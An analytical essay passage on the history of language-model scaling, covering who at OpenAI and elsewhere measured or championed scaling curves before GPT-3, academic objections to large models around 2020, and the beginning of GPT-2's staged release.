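The originators provided most of the direction. They made the forecast, designed the project and ran much of the training. Their colleagues did a large part of the engineering, and Radford had found the effect that made the model interesting. Without the originators, OpenAI would therefore have lost the people who had calculated that training a very large model was worthwhile, but kept many of those who knew how to do it.

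The statement dates from May 2020, before anyone had a stake in Anthropic's reputation. Amodei still had an interest in it, as one of the ten people who wrote the paper. Sutskever, who was not one of them, has since given much the same account. In a 2024 conference talk transcribed in *Pre training Is Dead*, he singled out Radford, Kaplan and Amodei "for really making this work". By then he had left OpenAI and ran his own company, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the head of Anthropic. He also named Radford first, and Radford is the only one of the three who never joined Anthropic.

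Radford's part is easy to underrate because he seldom speaks in public. He led the work on the first GPT, helped build the datasets for both 2020 papers, worked on the Transformer code for the scaling experiments and advised the GPT-3 team on language. The scaling laws described how Transformer language models improve, and Radford had done more than anyone else at OpenAI to make those models worth improving.

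The GPT-3 paper credits Sutskever with early advocacy of scaling and with advising five colleagues, including Radford, but not with any experiments. He was also OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and a review of *The Scaling Era*, an oral history of the period, calls him the loudest evangelist for scaling for years. His July 2017 email about hardware fits that description. His presence is the main reason to think OpenAI could have made the same bet on scaling without the originators.

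Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not co-author either paper. Brown and colleagues thank him and three others for helping to run evaluations. They also thank David Luan, who later described Google's failure to build GPT-3, for his early support in scaling up the project at OpenAI.

### Rival accounts of the credit

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future cofounders were "among the first to recognize" the scaling laws, or scaling hypothesis, in 2019 and 2020. They were probably among the first to believe in it, although Sutskever has at least as good a claim, but other groups had already measured and published scaling curves. Amodei had seen some of them first-hand at Baidu, which he joined in November 2014, according to Big Technology. He recalled that the "very smooth trends" in Baidu's speech-recognition experiments made a big impression on him. He therefore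 brought the idea with him to OpenAI, where he found Sutskever already promoting it.

Amodei also recalled forecasting that the trends would continue when models cost $100 million, a billion or ten billion dollars. Kaplan and colleagues were more cautious in the scaling-laws paper, which contains no such forecast. They expected their laws to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, which would cost about $14 million at Branwen's price for GPT-3, or $140 million if the limit were ten times higher. Amodei may have been thinking of private forecasts, or of the models' abilities rather than their loss.

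Later in the same answer, Amodei said that OpenAI's leadership was on board with the scaling hypothesis, although many people inside and outside the company were not. He was explaining why he had left, and he had little reason to be generous to Sam Altman and the others who stayed. If he is right, the originators did not have to win over reluctant bosses for the company to put half of its compute into GPT-3. They may still have been needed to work out how large the model should be and to get it built.

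Karen Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI since before GPT-3, credits the company as a whole with great influence. Wink (2025), in a blog post about Hao's book *Empire of AI*, writes that, according to the book, nobody else could have done what OpenAI did, at least not yet. Shortform's study guide to the book describes the company as acting on a "scaling doctrine". In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao calls the pursuit of general intelligence "a faith-based idea" and denies that the present industry was inevitable.

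If Hao is right about OpenAI's faith in scaling, the people matter more than the measurements, because a rival could have copied OpenAI's curves without sharing that faith. Without OpenAI, there would then have been a long delay. But we could conclude little about what would have happened without the originators, since Altman and Sutskever shared the faith too. The claim that nobody else could have done it is also more convincing about the rush of money after ChatGPT than about GPT-3. Microsoft had a model a tenth of the size three months before GPT-3 came out, and Google had more chips than anyone.

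Some evidence about the early years emerged in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman and Brockman of turning the nonprofit into a moneymaking business behind his back. Brockman testified on 5 May that Musk had called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). A news report reposted as *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* identifies Radford as the researcher who had shown it to Musk, and cites Brockman as saying that Radford was so demoralised he almost gave up AI research.

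Brockman was a defendant and had a strong reason to make Musk look foolish. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The court did not have to decide who deserved credit for scaling. Still, if the story is even roughly true, OpenAI's language work might have ended when it had barely begun, and its survival then depended on someone who was never at Anthropic.

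The people involved were already fighting over credit. In 2026 Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* published a long account of the split between Amodei's group and OpenAI. The version in the Greek newspaper To Vima lists disputes over "power and credit", as well as safety, among the reasons for leaving. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* and the news site ChainCatcher both retell her report, so neither independently confirms it. According to ChainCatcher, Amodei, then research director, refused to let Brockman interfere in the language-model project, and Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, threatened to resign from that role. Brockman may therefore be missing from the author lists more because he lost that argument than because he lacked interest. Without the originators, he might well have helped to build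 the model himself.

The same account suggests that OpenAI came close to having to continue without Amodei. ChainCatcher writes that after Musk stepped down in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay only if Brockman and Sutskever were no longer in charge. Altman accepted, but also promised those two that they could fire him. If Amodei had learned of that promise and left that year, OpenAI would still have had Radford, Sutskever and the first GPT, but not the person who later designed GPT-3, and perhaps not the scaling laws he used to decide how large to make it.

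## Who held the idea or measured it before 2020

If OpenAI had lost Amodei in 2018, the remaining staff could still have found scaling curves in the published literature. Researchers had been fitting power laws to the performance of learning programs since at least 1993, and in 2019 a group centred on MIT published a formula that accounted for both model size and data. Nvidia and Microsoft had also begun to build models with billions of parameters. But nobody outside OpenAI combined scaling curves, the conviction that scaling would work, and the money for a very expensive training run.

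### Learning curves before deep learning

In 1993 a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories had more designs for digit-reading programs than it had time to train. The obvious shortcut was to try each design on a small part of the data and keep the winner, but a design that wins with 10,000 examples can lose once there are more than 15,000. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, fitted a curve to each design instead:

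test error ≈ a + b / Dᵅ

D is the number of training examples, and a is the error that no amount of data removes. The error on the training examples rises towards the same limit from below, roughly as a − b / Dᵅ. Half the sum of the two errors therefore gives a, and half the difference shows how fast the curve is falling, so a few small runs are enough to fit it. The team tried this on a new version of LeNet, a digit-reading network. From three smaller runs, they predicted that it would make less than half as many errors as the old version after training on all 60,000 digits. The full run would take three weeks. The team went ahead, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

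OpenAI later used its curves in much the same way, to justify an expensive run with cheap ones. But the Bell Labs formula has no term for network size, and the team used it to choose between designs. Cortes and Jackel also patented a way to find the limit that poor data places on accuracy, in *Method and apparatus for determining the limit on learning machine accuracy*.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill (2001) tested the effect of training on much more text. They pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were online, while most of the field still compared algorithms after training them on a million words or less. Their task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two". Any correctly written text supplies the answers, so they could train on up to a billion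 words without paying anyone to label them. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they examined the remaining mistakes to find out when more data would stop helping. The Baidu group later reread their results and thought the errors had followed a power law.

Google was the first to invest heavily on the basis of such a curve. Franz Och, who had joined the company in 2004, showed it to translation researchers at a workshop in 2005. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes the talk from the memory of a co-author who attended. Och's bar chart showed translation quality rising by about the same amount each time Google doubled the training text. The last system used more than a trillion words and over a thousand processor cores, and it beat everything else by a margin the audience had thought impossible. Its language model was an n-gram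 model, which is essentially a very large table of how often short sequences of words occur.

In the short race that followed, other groups built n-gram models from web-scale text in 2006 and 2007. Google's own paper by Thorsten Brants and colleagues ended the race in 2007, at the limits of the hardware. Saphra and colleagues write that these groups were using advances in hardware that translation researchers had overlooked, so this was a small hardware overhang. No academic group with modest machines won convincingly at translation into English until 2013. The episode is the nearest precedent for GPT-3, because a company's demonstration changed what its rivals attempted within about two years. But Google did not need any view about general intelligence to pay for it, because the curve measured translation quality and Google was about to launch a translation service.

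### Forecasts based on computing power

Other people came to believe in scale without learning curves. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when machines would match it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a history of his forecasts, he recalls that his first estimate, written up in 1974, was about 10¹² operations a second. AI researchers' computers at the time ran at about a millionth of that speed, and his readers found the estimate horribly pessimistic. He thought a million of Intel's new single-chip computers might be enough, given an "Apollo scale effort".

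By 1998 the estimate had grown a hundredfold. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s, and argued that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

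Moravec believed in scale, but that belief gave nobody a reason to train a particular network. He was estimating the computation needed to run a mind, and training one can take far more. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, repeating GPT-3's training would take about a hundred years.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, also based his forecasts largely on the growth of computing power. On his blog at the end of 2011, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimate. He is a more telling case than Moravec because he helped run a laboratory, which later had Google's money. DeepMind had a leader who believed strongly in compute four years before OpenAI existed, yet it did not build a large language model before GPT-3.

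### Baidu's curves

Hestness and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to check whether power laws held across different fields. They found one in each field they tested, but the exponents differed greatly.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed to cut the error by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 29 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 11 times |
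| Translation | −0.128 | 6 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 2 times |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 2 times |

The rows don't all use the same measure of error, so the comparison is rough, but language modelling gained by far the least from extra data. A company reading this table in 2017 would sensibly have spent its money on speech and images first.

The group also found that a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different recurrent networks had nearly the same exponent for predicting words. More data could therefore keep reducing the error long after the gain from a new design had run out. For the word models, doubling the text required only about 1.6 times as many parameters.

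The Baidu researchers drew mostly practical conclusions. Engineers could compare designs on small datasets, because the ranking should hold on larger ones, and could treat a departure from the curve as a sign of a training problem. When the group's own language models drifted off the curve, it changed the training settings and closed much of the gap. Chip designers could estimate how much accuracy a faster chip would bring. The researchers stressed the importance of continued growth in computing, but also encouraged others to look for ways to make the curve steeper, which would greatly reduce the data needed for language tasks.

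This work had some connection to OpenAI's through Dario Amodei, the first author of the paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech-recognition system. Among earlier power laws, Hestness and colleagues cite one from that paper, measured on a network with a fixed 68 million parameters. But Amodei had left Baidu before the 2017 study, so the study would probably exist even without the originators.

### A formula for size and data together

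In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined the separate curves. In the notation used for language models, their central formula is:

error ≈ a / Dᵅ + b / Nᵝ + c

The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is the error from having too small a model, and c is the error that never goes away. If a laboratory trains a model of fixed size on more data, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not, so the curve flattens. The full version also includes a correction for models that still do little better than guessing.

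The team then worked out the cheapest way to reach a given error. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and for a fixed error that product is smallest when:

α × a / Dᵅ = β × b / Nᵝ

A model is compute-optimal when 1% more data would lower its error by exactly as much as 1% more parameters, so a laboratory gains nothing by shifting compute from one to the other. This rule was published before OpenAI's, and DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's advice uses a formula of the same form.

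Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula predicted well within the range they tested. When they fitted it to image models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the full data, its predictions for the larger ones were off by 4.5% on average. In a similar test on 100 million words from Wikipedia, they were off by 0.5%. But the largest language model had only 41 million parameters, and GPT-3 is more than 4,000 times larger. They presented the formula as a way to design networks and save computation, which they thought mattered for the environment as well as the budget, rather than as a proposal to build the largest model in the world.

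### Larger models at Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia and Microsoft built very large models without first publishing a scaling law. Nvidia's *Megatron-LM* (2019) is mainly about engineering. A model with 8 billion parameters was too large to train in the memory of one GPU, so the team divided the multiplications inside each layer among several. Nvidia sells GPUs, so it had an interest in showing customers how to train models that need many of them.

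In *A 17-billion-parameter language model by Microsoft*, Rosset wrote that the company built the model following "the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". He mentioned BERT and GPT-2, and suggested uses such as helping people write and summarising long texts. Neurohive's *Microsoft Trained The Largest NLP Model with 17 Billion Parameters* describes a Transformer with 78 layers and about twice the parameters of Nvidia's model. BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020) reproduces the announcement's chart, which compares how well the two models predicted text.

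Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020, weeks after OpenAI published its scaling laws, so the paper is very unlikely to have prompted the project. Other influence from OpenAI is harder to rule out. Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since July 2019. Nvidia's model was essentially an enlarged GPT-2, and Amodei was one of GPT-2's six authors. Without the originators, both companies might have had a less impressive example to follow.

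*Bigger is Better*, a research summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the growth of language models at this time to an arms race. That seems fair for parameter counts, but the training runs still used little compute by GPT-3's standards. Turing-NLG very probably fell short of the 10²³ FLOP in Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model, since reaching it would have required about a trillion training tokens, over three times as many as GPT-3 processed.

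The record size for dense models doubled in the five months between Nvidia's paper and Microsoft's announcement. At that rate, somebody would have reached 175 billion parameters in mid-2021, about a year after GPT-3. Two models from two companies are a poor basis for a forecast, and each doubling costs more than the last. As of October 2020, Branwen had found no dense model larger than Turing-NLG outside OpenAI, which also suggests that the pace might not have lasted. Given the calculation, though, a delay of many years shouldn't be the default assumption.

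### Whether these were the same discovery

Similar curves are not enough to establish multiple discovery. Finding that translation improves with more text is different from finding that a general language model improves with more parameters, and neither finding commits anyone to pay for a very large training run.

| Work | Measurement | Belief that scale leads to general intelligence | Spending on scale | What was missing |
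|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | Error against data | None stated | Three weeks of training | Model size |
| Banko and Brill | Error against data | None stated | Little | A general task |
| Google's n-gram models | Translation quality against data | None stated | Heavy for its time | A model that could do more than count phrases |
| Moravec and Legg | None of learning | Strong | None on language models | A network to scale and a curve for it |
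| Baidu | Error and model size against data | None stated | About 50 GPU-years of tests | A network that trains quickly on many chips |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Error against data and model size | None stated | Little | Tests at large scale |
| Nvidia and Microsoft | No general law | A trend towards better results | Models of 8 and 17 billion parameters | A reason to go ten times further |

Rosenfeld and colleagues come closest to a multiple discovery of the measurement. They found their formula independently of OpenAI's paper, and it serves the same purpose as OpenAI's combined equations. Baidu's finding is similar, but it describes how error falls with more data when researchers choose a suitable model for each amount of data. OpenAI added compute as a separate variable and tested a far wider range of sizes. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already fitted their formula to a Transformer,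 but only a small one.

### Why Baidu's curves did not start a race

The Baidu group calculated what its curves implied for giant models, and the results were discouraging. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) set a target in each field and worked out what it would take to reach it. For predicting text one character at a time, the target was 0.7 bits per character, the human level that Branwen later used too. The model would need 146 billion parameters, close to GPT-3's 175 billion, and a single fast chip would take about 9,600 years to go through the training text once. An easier target for predicting words called for 23.8 billion parameters and 84 years.

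The three researchers treated this as a problem for chip designers. They calculated that a simplified version of the word model, spread over 2,048 chips, could make one pass through the text in about a week. But the chips would have used only 14.5% of their computing capacity, largely because recurrent networks need so much memory and communication. The researchers asked for chips with larger memories and did not propose that Baidu or anyone else build the model.

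The models needed less arithmetic than those centuries suggest. The original word model comes to about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly what Google used for T5 in the same year. The character model comes to 3.8 × 10²⁴, about twelve times as much as GPT-3. A rich company could have afforded the word model, but the design would have wasted most of the hardware's capacity. Baidu's projections still assumed recurrent networks, even though the Transformer had been public since June 2017.

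The reward also looked modest. The target for the word model was to lower the loss from 3.37 to 2.48, which would raise the typical probability it gave to the right word from about 3% to 8%. Hestness and colleagues had described language models as important components of speech recognisers and translation systems. As long as people saw them that way, 84 years of chip time was a lot of computing for a better component. GPT-3 made the reward look larger by showing that the same improvement in prediction could produce a system that did many tasks by itself.

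Baidu's work spread mostly through people who moved to other laboratories. Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, who co-wrote the 2017 study, went to Google and co-wrote the T5 paper. Mostofa Patwary, who also worked on the 2017 study, co-wrote the Megatron-LM paper at Nvidia with Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, who had both worked on Deep Speech 2 with Amodei. By the end of 2019, people who had seen smooth curves at Baidu were building some of the largest language models at OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. It is therefore hard to believe that the idea would have died out without its originators. But these laboratories can't be counted as having reached it independently, since several of them may have drawn on the same experience.

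### Known curves and expensive runs

There is a good case that OpenAI discovered little in its scaling-laws paper. The basic form of the law was decades old, Baidu had shown that it held across several fields, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had already included model size and the best use of compute. Later researchers often give the three groups equal credit. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of translation, cites all of them for the single finding that test loss falls predictably as a power law. Someone still had to repeat the measurement with larger Transformers, so if measurement were all that mattered, the originators might have brought it forward by a year or two.

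But knowing the curve is not enough to justify spending millions. A manager could have doubted OpenAI's curves in January 2020, and would have had even more reason to doubt Rosenfeld's formula, whose data stopped at much smaller language models. Even if the curve held, the result might have been only a better component for Google Translate.

Google's n-gram models show that a curve can be enough to justify larger models when it measures something a company already sells. Och did not need to persuade anyone that better translations were worth having. For language models in general, nobody knew what a lower loss would make possible until somebody had paid for a very large model and tried it. The originators' main advantage over Baidu and MIT was therefore that they worked at a laboratory willing to pay for such a model before knowing what it could do.

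## Academic doubts about scale around 2019 and 2020

In 2019 and 2020, respected academics raised objections to very large language models. Some objected to the expense, or to comparing models trained on very different amounts of text. Others denied that a model could learn the meaning of words from text at all. A company could accept the first two objections and still build a very large model, but if models couldn't learn meaning from text, a much larger one might be a waste of money.

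### Expense and exclusion

In June 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing), which estimated the energy used and carbon dioxide emitted in training several well-known models. They ran each model for up to a day, measured how much power the chips drew, and multiplied by the published training time. They then added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the total to emissions using the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

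| Training run | Price of cloud computing | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| The larger original Transformer | $289 to $981 | 192 pounds |
| The smaller BERT, on GPUs | $3,751 to $12,571 | 1,438 pounds |
| GPT-2 | $12,902 to $43,008 | No estimate |
| An automated search for a better Transformer, on GPUs | $942,973 to $3,201,722 | 626,155 pounds |

The last figure is about what five cars emit in their lifetimes, fuel included. The search improved the best translation score by only 0.1 points. But the estimate depended heavily on the hardware. Strubell and colleagues estimated that the same search would cost $44,055 to $146,848 on Google's own chips, and Google researchers later calculated that the real emissions had been far lower. The search is also a poor guide to the cost of training one large model, because it involved training many small ones.

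Strubell and colleagues' stronger evidence came from their own work on a program for analysing sentences. Training it once would have cost $52 to $175 in the cloud. Developing it took 4,789 training runs over about six months, or 27 years of GPU time, which would have cost $103,000 to $350,000. They also observed that the models using the most computation were getting the best scores. They argued that researchers without industrial hardware therefore could not test their best ideas, while groups that already had money would get the results that attract more of it. They wanted governments to pay for a shared computing centre for academics, and they wanted everyone to work on efficiency.

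A month later Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, gave the name "Red AI" to research that in effect buys better results with computing power. They broke down its cost like this:

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

Schwartz and colleagues divided the computation behind a machine learning result into three factors: the computation needed to process one example, the number of examples, and the number of experiments needed to find good settings. All three had been growing, with diminishing returns from each, because steady gains in accuracy required exponentially more resources. In a sample of 60 papers from three conferences, between 75% and 90% of the papers at each conference aimed to improve accuracy. At two of the conferences, far fewer aimed to improve efficiency. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report the total number of operations behind each result, so that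 they could compete to reduce it as well as to improve accuracy.

Schwartz and colleagues reprinted Amodei and Hernandez's chart of the growth in training compute, but treated it as a warning. They conceded that spending more on models still improved results, at a falling rate, and called the point of saturation an important open question. They agreed with OpenAI about the shape of the curve, since a power law is itself a pattern of diminishing returns, but disagreed about whether the next improvement was worth its price.

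GPT-3 largely settled that question for companies, but it strengthened the complaint about access. Branwen estimated that training it cost $5 million, more than a hundred times the highest estimate for GPT-2. *Green AI* (2020) appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that November, half a year after GPT-3 came out. By then, far fewer researchers could hope to repeat the leading work.

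### How much text a learner needs

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, the cognitive scientist Linzen (2020) objected that leaderboards ranked language models by their test scores and ignored how much text each had trained on. BERT trained on 3.3 billion words in 2018. A year later, T5 trained on about 130 billion and scored more than 20 points higher on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Both were Transformers with similar training objectives, so Linzen did not attribute the jump to a major advance in design.

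A person hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. If the goal is a program that learns language as people do, a design that does fairly well after training on 50 million words may be more promising than T5, but it will rank below T5 on every leaderboard. Researchers might then spend years improving designs that work only with a thousand times more text than any child gets. Defenders of large models often replied that children also see and touch the world. Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for a difference that large.

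He also objected that researchers usually took the training and test examples from the same source, so a model could score well by using accidental patterns in it. In one collection, paid workers wrote sentences that contradicted a given sentence, often by just inserting "not", and models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contained a negation. BERT did well on a similar collection, yet was likely to treat "the detective followed the suspect" as implying that the suspect followed the detective.

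Linzen asked for leaderboards with a fixed and fairly small training text, and for tests that favoured models able to do a new task with minimal instruction. GPT-3, released the same month, could learn tasks from a few examples, as Linzen had hoped, but it processed about 214 billion words' worth of tokens in training, over 2,000 times as many words as a child is exposed to. Training on more text had thus brought models closer to one human-like ability without making them more data-efficient. The complaint about data efficiency has lasted, and Patel's 2026 paraphrase of Sutton's objection to language models is much the same. But it gave companies no reason to hold back from scaling, because Linzen accepted that such models had considerable value in applications, and a company that can get text cheaply has little reason to care how much a child would need.

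### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the more radical objection in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020). The paper grew out of a long Twitter argument in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on the dispute. It won best thematic paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main organisation in the field. Linzen had written his paper for the same theme, which was taking stock of the field's progress.

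The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and those intentions are usually about something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form.
3. Nobody can work out a relation from one side of it alone.

It follows that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however large it is and however much text it reads.

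They illustrated this with two English speakers who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how the second speaker will reply. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the first speaker describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can probably get by with praise, because it has seen people respond that way to good news. Then a bear attacks, and the first speaker asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent anything useful.

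The example is vivid partly because the octopus has read only the messages of two people who rarely discussed bears. A model trained on the web has read hunting stories, camping advice and physics textbooks, and can combine them. This is an objection to the third premise. What people write about the world depends on how the world is, so a large enough body of text contains a great deal of information about it. Branwen's argument about pronouns and ice cream relies on the same idea.

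Bender and Koller could answer that reconstructing a pattern still isn't understanding. If meaning by definition requires a link to the world that text can't supply, they are right, but then their argument can't be used to predict which tasks a model will fail at. They did make a prediction with the bear example, and it has turned out badly, since current models readily suggest what to do with the sticks. These models are an imperfect test of the strict thesis, because many have also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers. But GPT-3 had trained on text alone, and it could already use a made-up word correctly after reading a definition. For somebody deciding whether to pay for a larger model, such results matter more than whether they count as understanding.

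### A disappointing paper that won a prize

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains. As evidence of the consensus, Branwen cited a post calling GPT-3 "a disappointing paper".

The pseudonymous blogger nost had meant that phrase more narrowly, explaining in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, but not necessarily the model. On most tasks GPT-3 had done about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller. Either the extra size had added very little or, as nost suspected, the tests had failed to show what it added. A language model learns to continue text as its writer would, mistakes included, so it may give a wrong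 answer even when it could produce the right one. A larger model may also score better only because it is better at inferring which task the examples are meant to show.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more dismissive in *MIT Technology Review* that August. They tested GPT-3's grasp of everyday life by giving it short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model's fluent writing hid a poor grasp of the world.

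GPT-3 did make the mistake, but it is weak evidence about scale. A story that dwells on a suspicious drink and a blocked nose sounds like the lead-up to a poisoning, so GPT-3 may have been imitating a thriller. More importantly, a failure at one size doesn't show that a larger model will fail too. As Branwen argued, sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but can't prove that it doesn't. Later models no longer make the mistake about the juice.

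nost had a better argument against the enthusiasts, because it granted them nearly everything. Even if loss keeps falling and a perfect predictor of text would need a large share of all human abilities, that does not tell us how fast a model gets smarter along the way. If the next noticeable step takes ten times the compute, companies will soon reach it. If the important abilities are hidden in the last tiny sliver of loss, they may never get there. In 2021 nost expected larger models to be very useful but "banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

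By that November nost no longer fully endorsed the post, and the forecast has since proved wrong, most plainly because later models have produced new mathematics. Newer training methods contributed to that result along with size. In 2020, though, the only way to settle the question was to train a bigger model.

In December 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best-paper awards. Opinion had clearly shifted over the previous six months, during which outsiders had been able to try the model. But a small committee chooses the winners, and it can honour an important result without accepting that further scaling leads to general intelligence.

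### What the field believed in 2022

The best evidence of wider opinion comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey conducted in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3. It asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results cover only the 327 respondents, out of 480, who had co-authored at least two ACL publications in the previous three years. They made up about 5% of everyone who met that criterion.

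Only 17% of survey respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents had expected 47% to agree. This was the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Expected to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
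| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 82% | At least 15 points fewer |

The 17% excludes anyone who expected scale to solve nine problems in ten, because the statement covers "any" important problem. But the statement is also weaker than the scaling hypothesis, in that it concerns only language and not general intelligence. 57% of respondents agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards general intelligence, so many evidently thought that scaling was achieving a lot but would not be enough. Half also expected that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, which models like GPT-3 don't use.

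The sample was not representative either. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the ACL's members, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Some 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry, and 82% of the academics said that private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of those in industry. People who held that view also tended to think the field too focused on scale. The correlation was 0.43, the strongest between answers in different parts of the survey. Some of the hostility to scale was therefore probably closer to Strubell's worry about exclusion than to a prediction that larger models would fail.

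Michael and colleagues show that belief in the scaling hypothesis had spread much less among experts than public discussion suggested. By then Google had already presented PaLM and Meta had released OPT-175B, so companies were building very large models before experts agreed about scale.

### Whose doubts mattered

In a 2026 talk at Stanford, Sam Altman said a whole generation of researchers had held the field back because they were too confident about what scaling could not do, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He was answering critics such as Yann LeCun, who has called large language models a dead end, and he suggested that some people had tied their identity to a position and could not let go of it. As evidence, he cited an OpenAI model that had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture, though he also said models still seem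 much worse than people at very long tasks that require judgment.

Altman runs a company that needs investors to believe in scaling, and he spoke after his own bet on it had succeeded. His charge fits Marcus and Davis fairly well, and Bender and Koller in part. It doesn't fit Strubell, Schwartz or Linzen, who accepted that larger models got better results but objected to their cost or purpose. University researchers were also unlikely to hold back companies that didn't need their permission. Microsoft announced its 17-billion-parameter model during these debates, and Meta released its counterpart to GPT-3 while LeCun, a prominent sceptic, was its chief AI scientist.

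If so few experts were convinced two years after GPT-3, people willing to put half a laboratory's compute behind a single model must have been even rarer in 2019. This makes the originators look harder to replace. But perhaps a dozen organisations could have paid for such a model, and in each of them a few believers with authority over the chips would have been enough, even if most of the field's thousands of researchers were unconvinced.

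Google may be the exception, because its researchers had a say in who got the chips, as Luan recalled. They published at the same conferences as the academics and probably shared many of their doubts. Each could slow a giant run by putting their own experiments first, whereas OpenAI's leadership could assign the compute to Amodei. Scepticism among ordinary researchers could therefore have delayed Google longer than Microsoft, and a successful demonstration from outside would have done more to change what Google built.

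## GPT-2's staged release and GPT-3's demonstrations as publicity

A demonstration can change what a company builds only if people there notice it. OpenAI could publish a model's method and test results, and separately draw attention to what the model could do. The papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 both described methods and test results, but GPT-2 was in the news from its first day, while the public hardly noticed GPT-3 for almost two months. OpenAI's choices about release explain much of that difference, and the originators did not make all of those choices. If publicity did more than research to spread the scaling hypothesis, the originators mattered less than their two 2020 papers suggest.

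*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of these choices. It draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and OpenAI staff from 2019 to 2021. Most of the interviewees appear under pseudonyms. The OpenAI interviewees had some reason to make the company's decisions look principled, though they also admitted to commercial and competitive motives.

### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

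OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper and a blog post. It had trained four versions, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but released only the smallest, citing concerns that people might use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The post included a sample in which GPT-2 was given the opening of an invented news story about scientists finding a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and continued it by introducing a biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. Text this good often took several attempts. In May OpenAI began to call its approach "staged release", which meant publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

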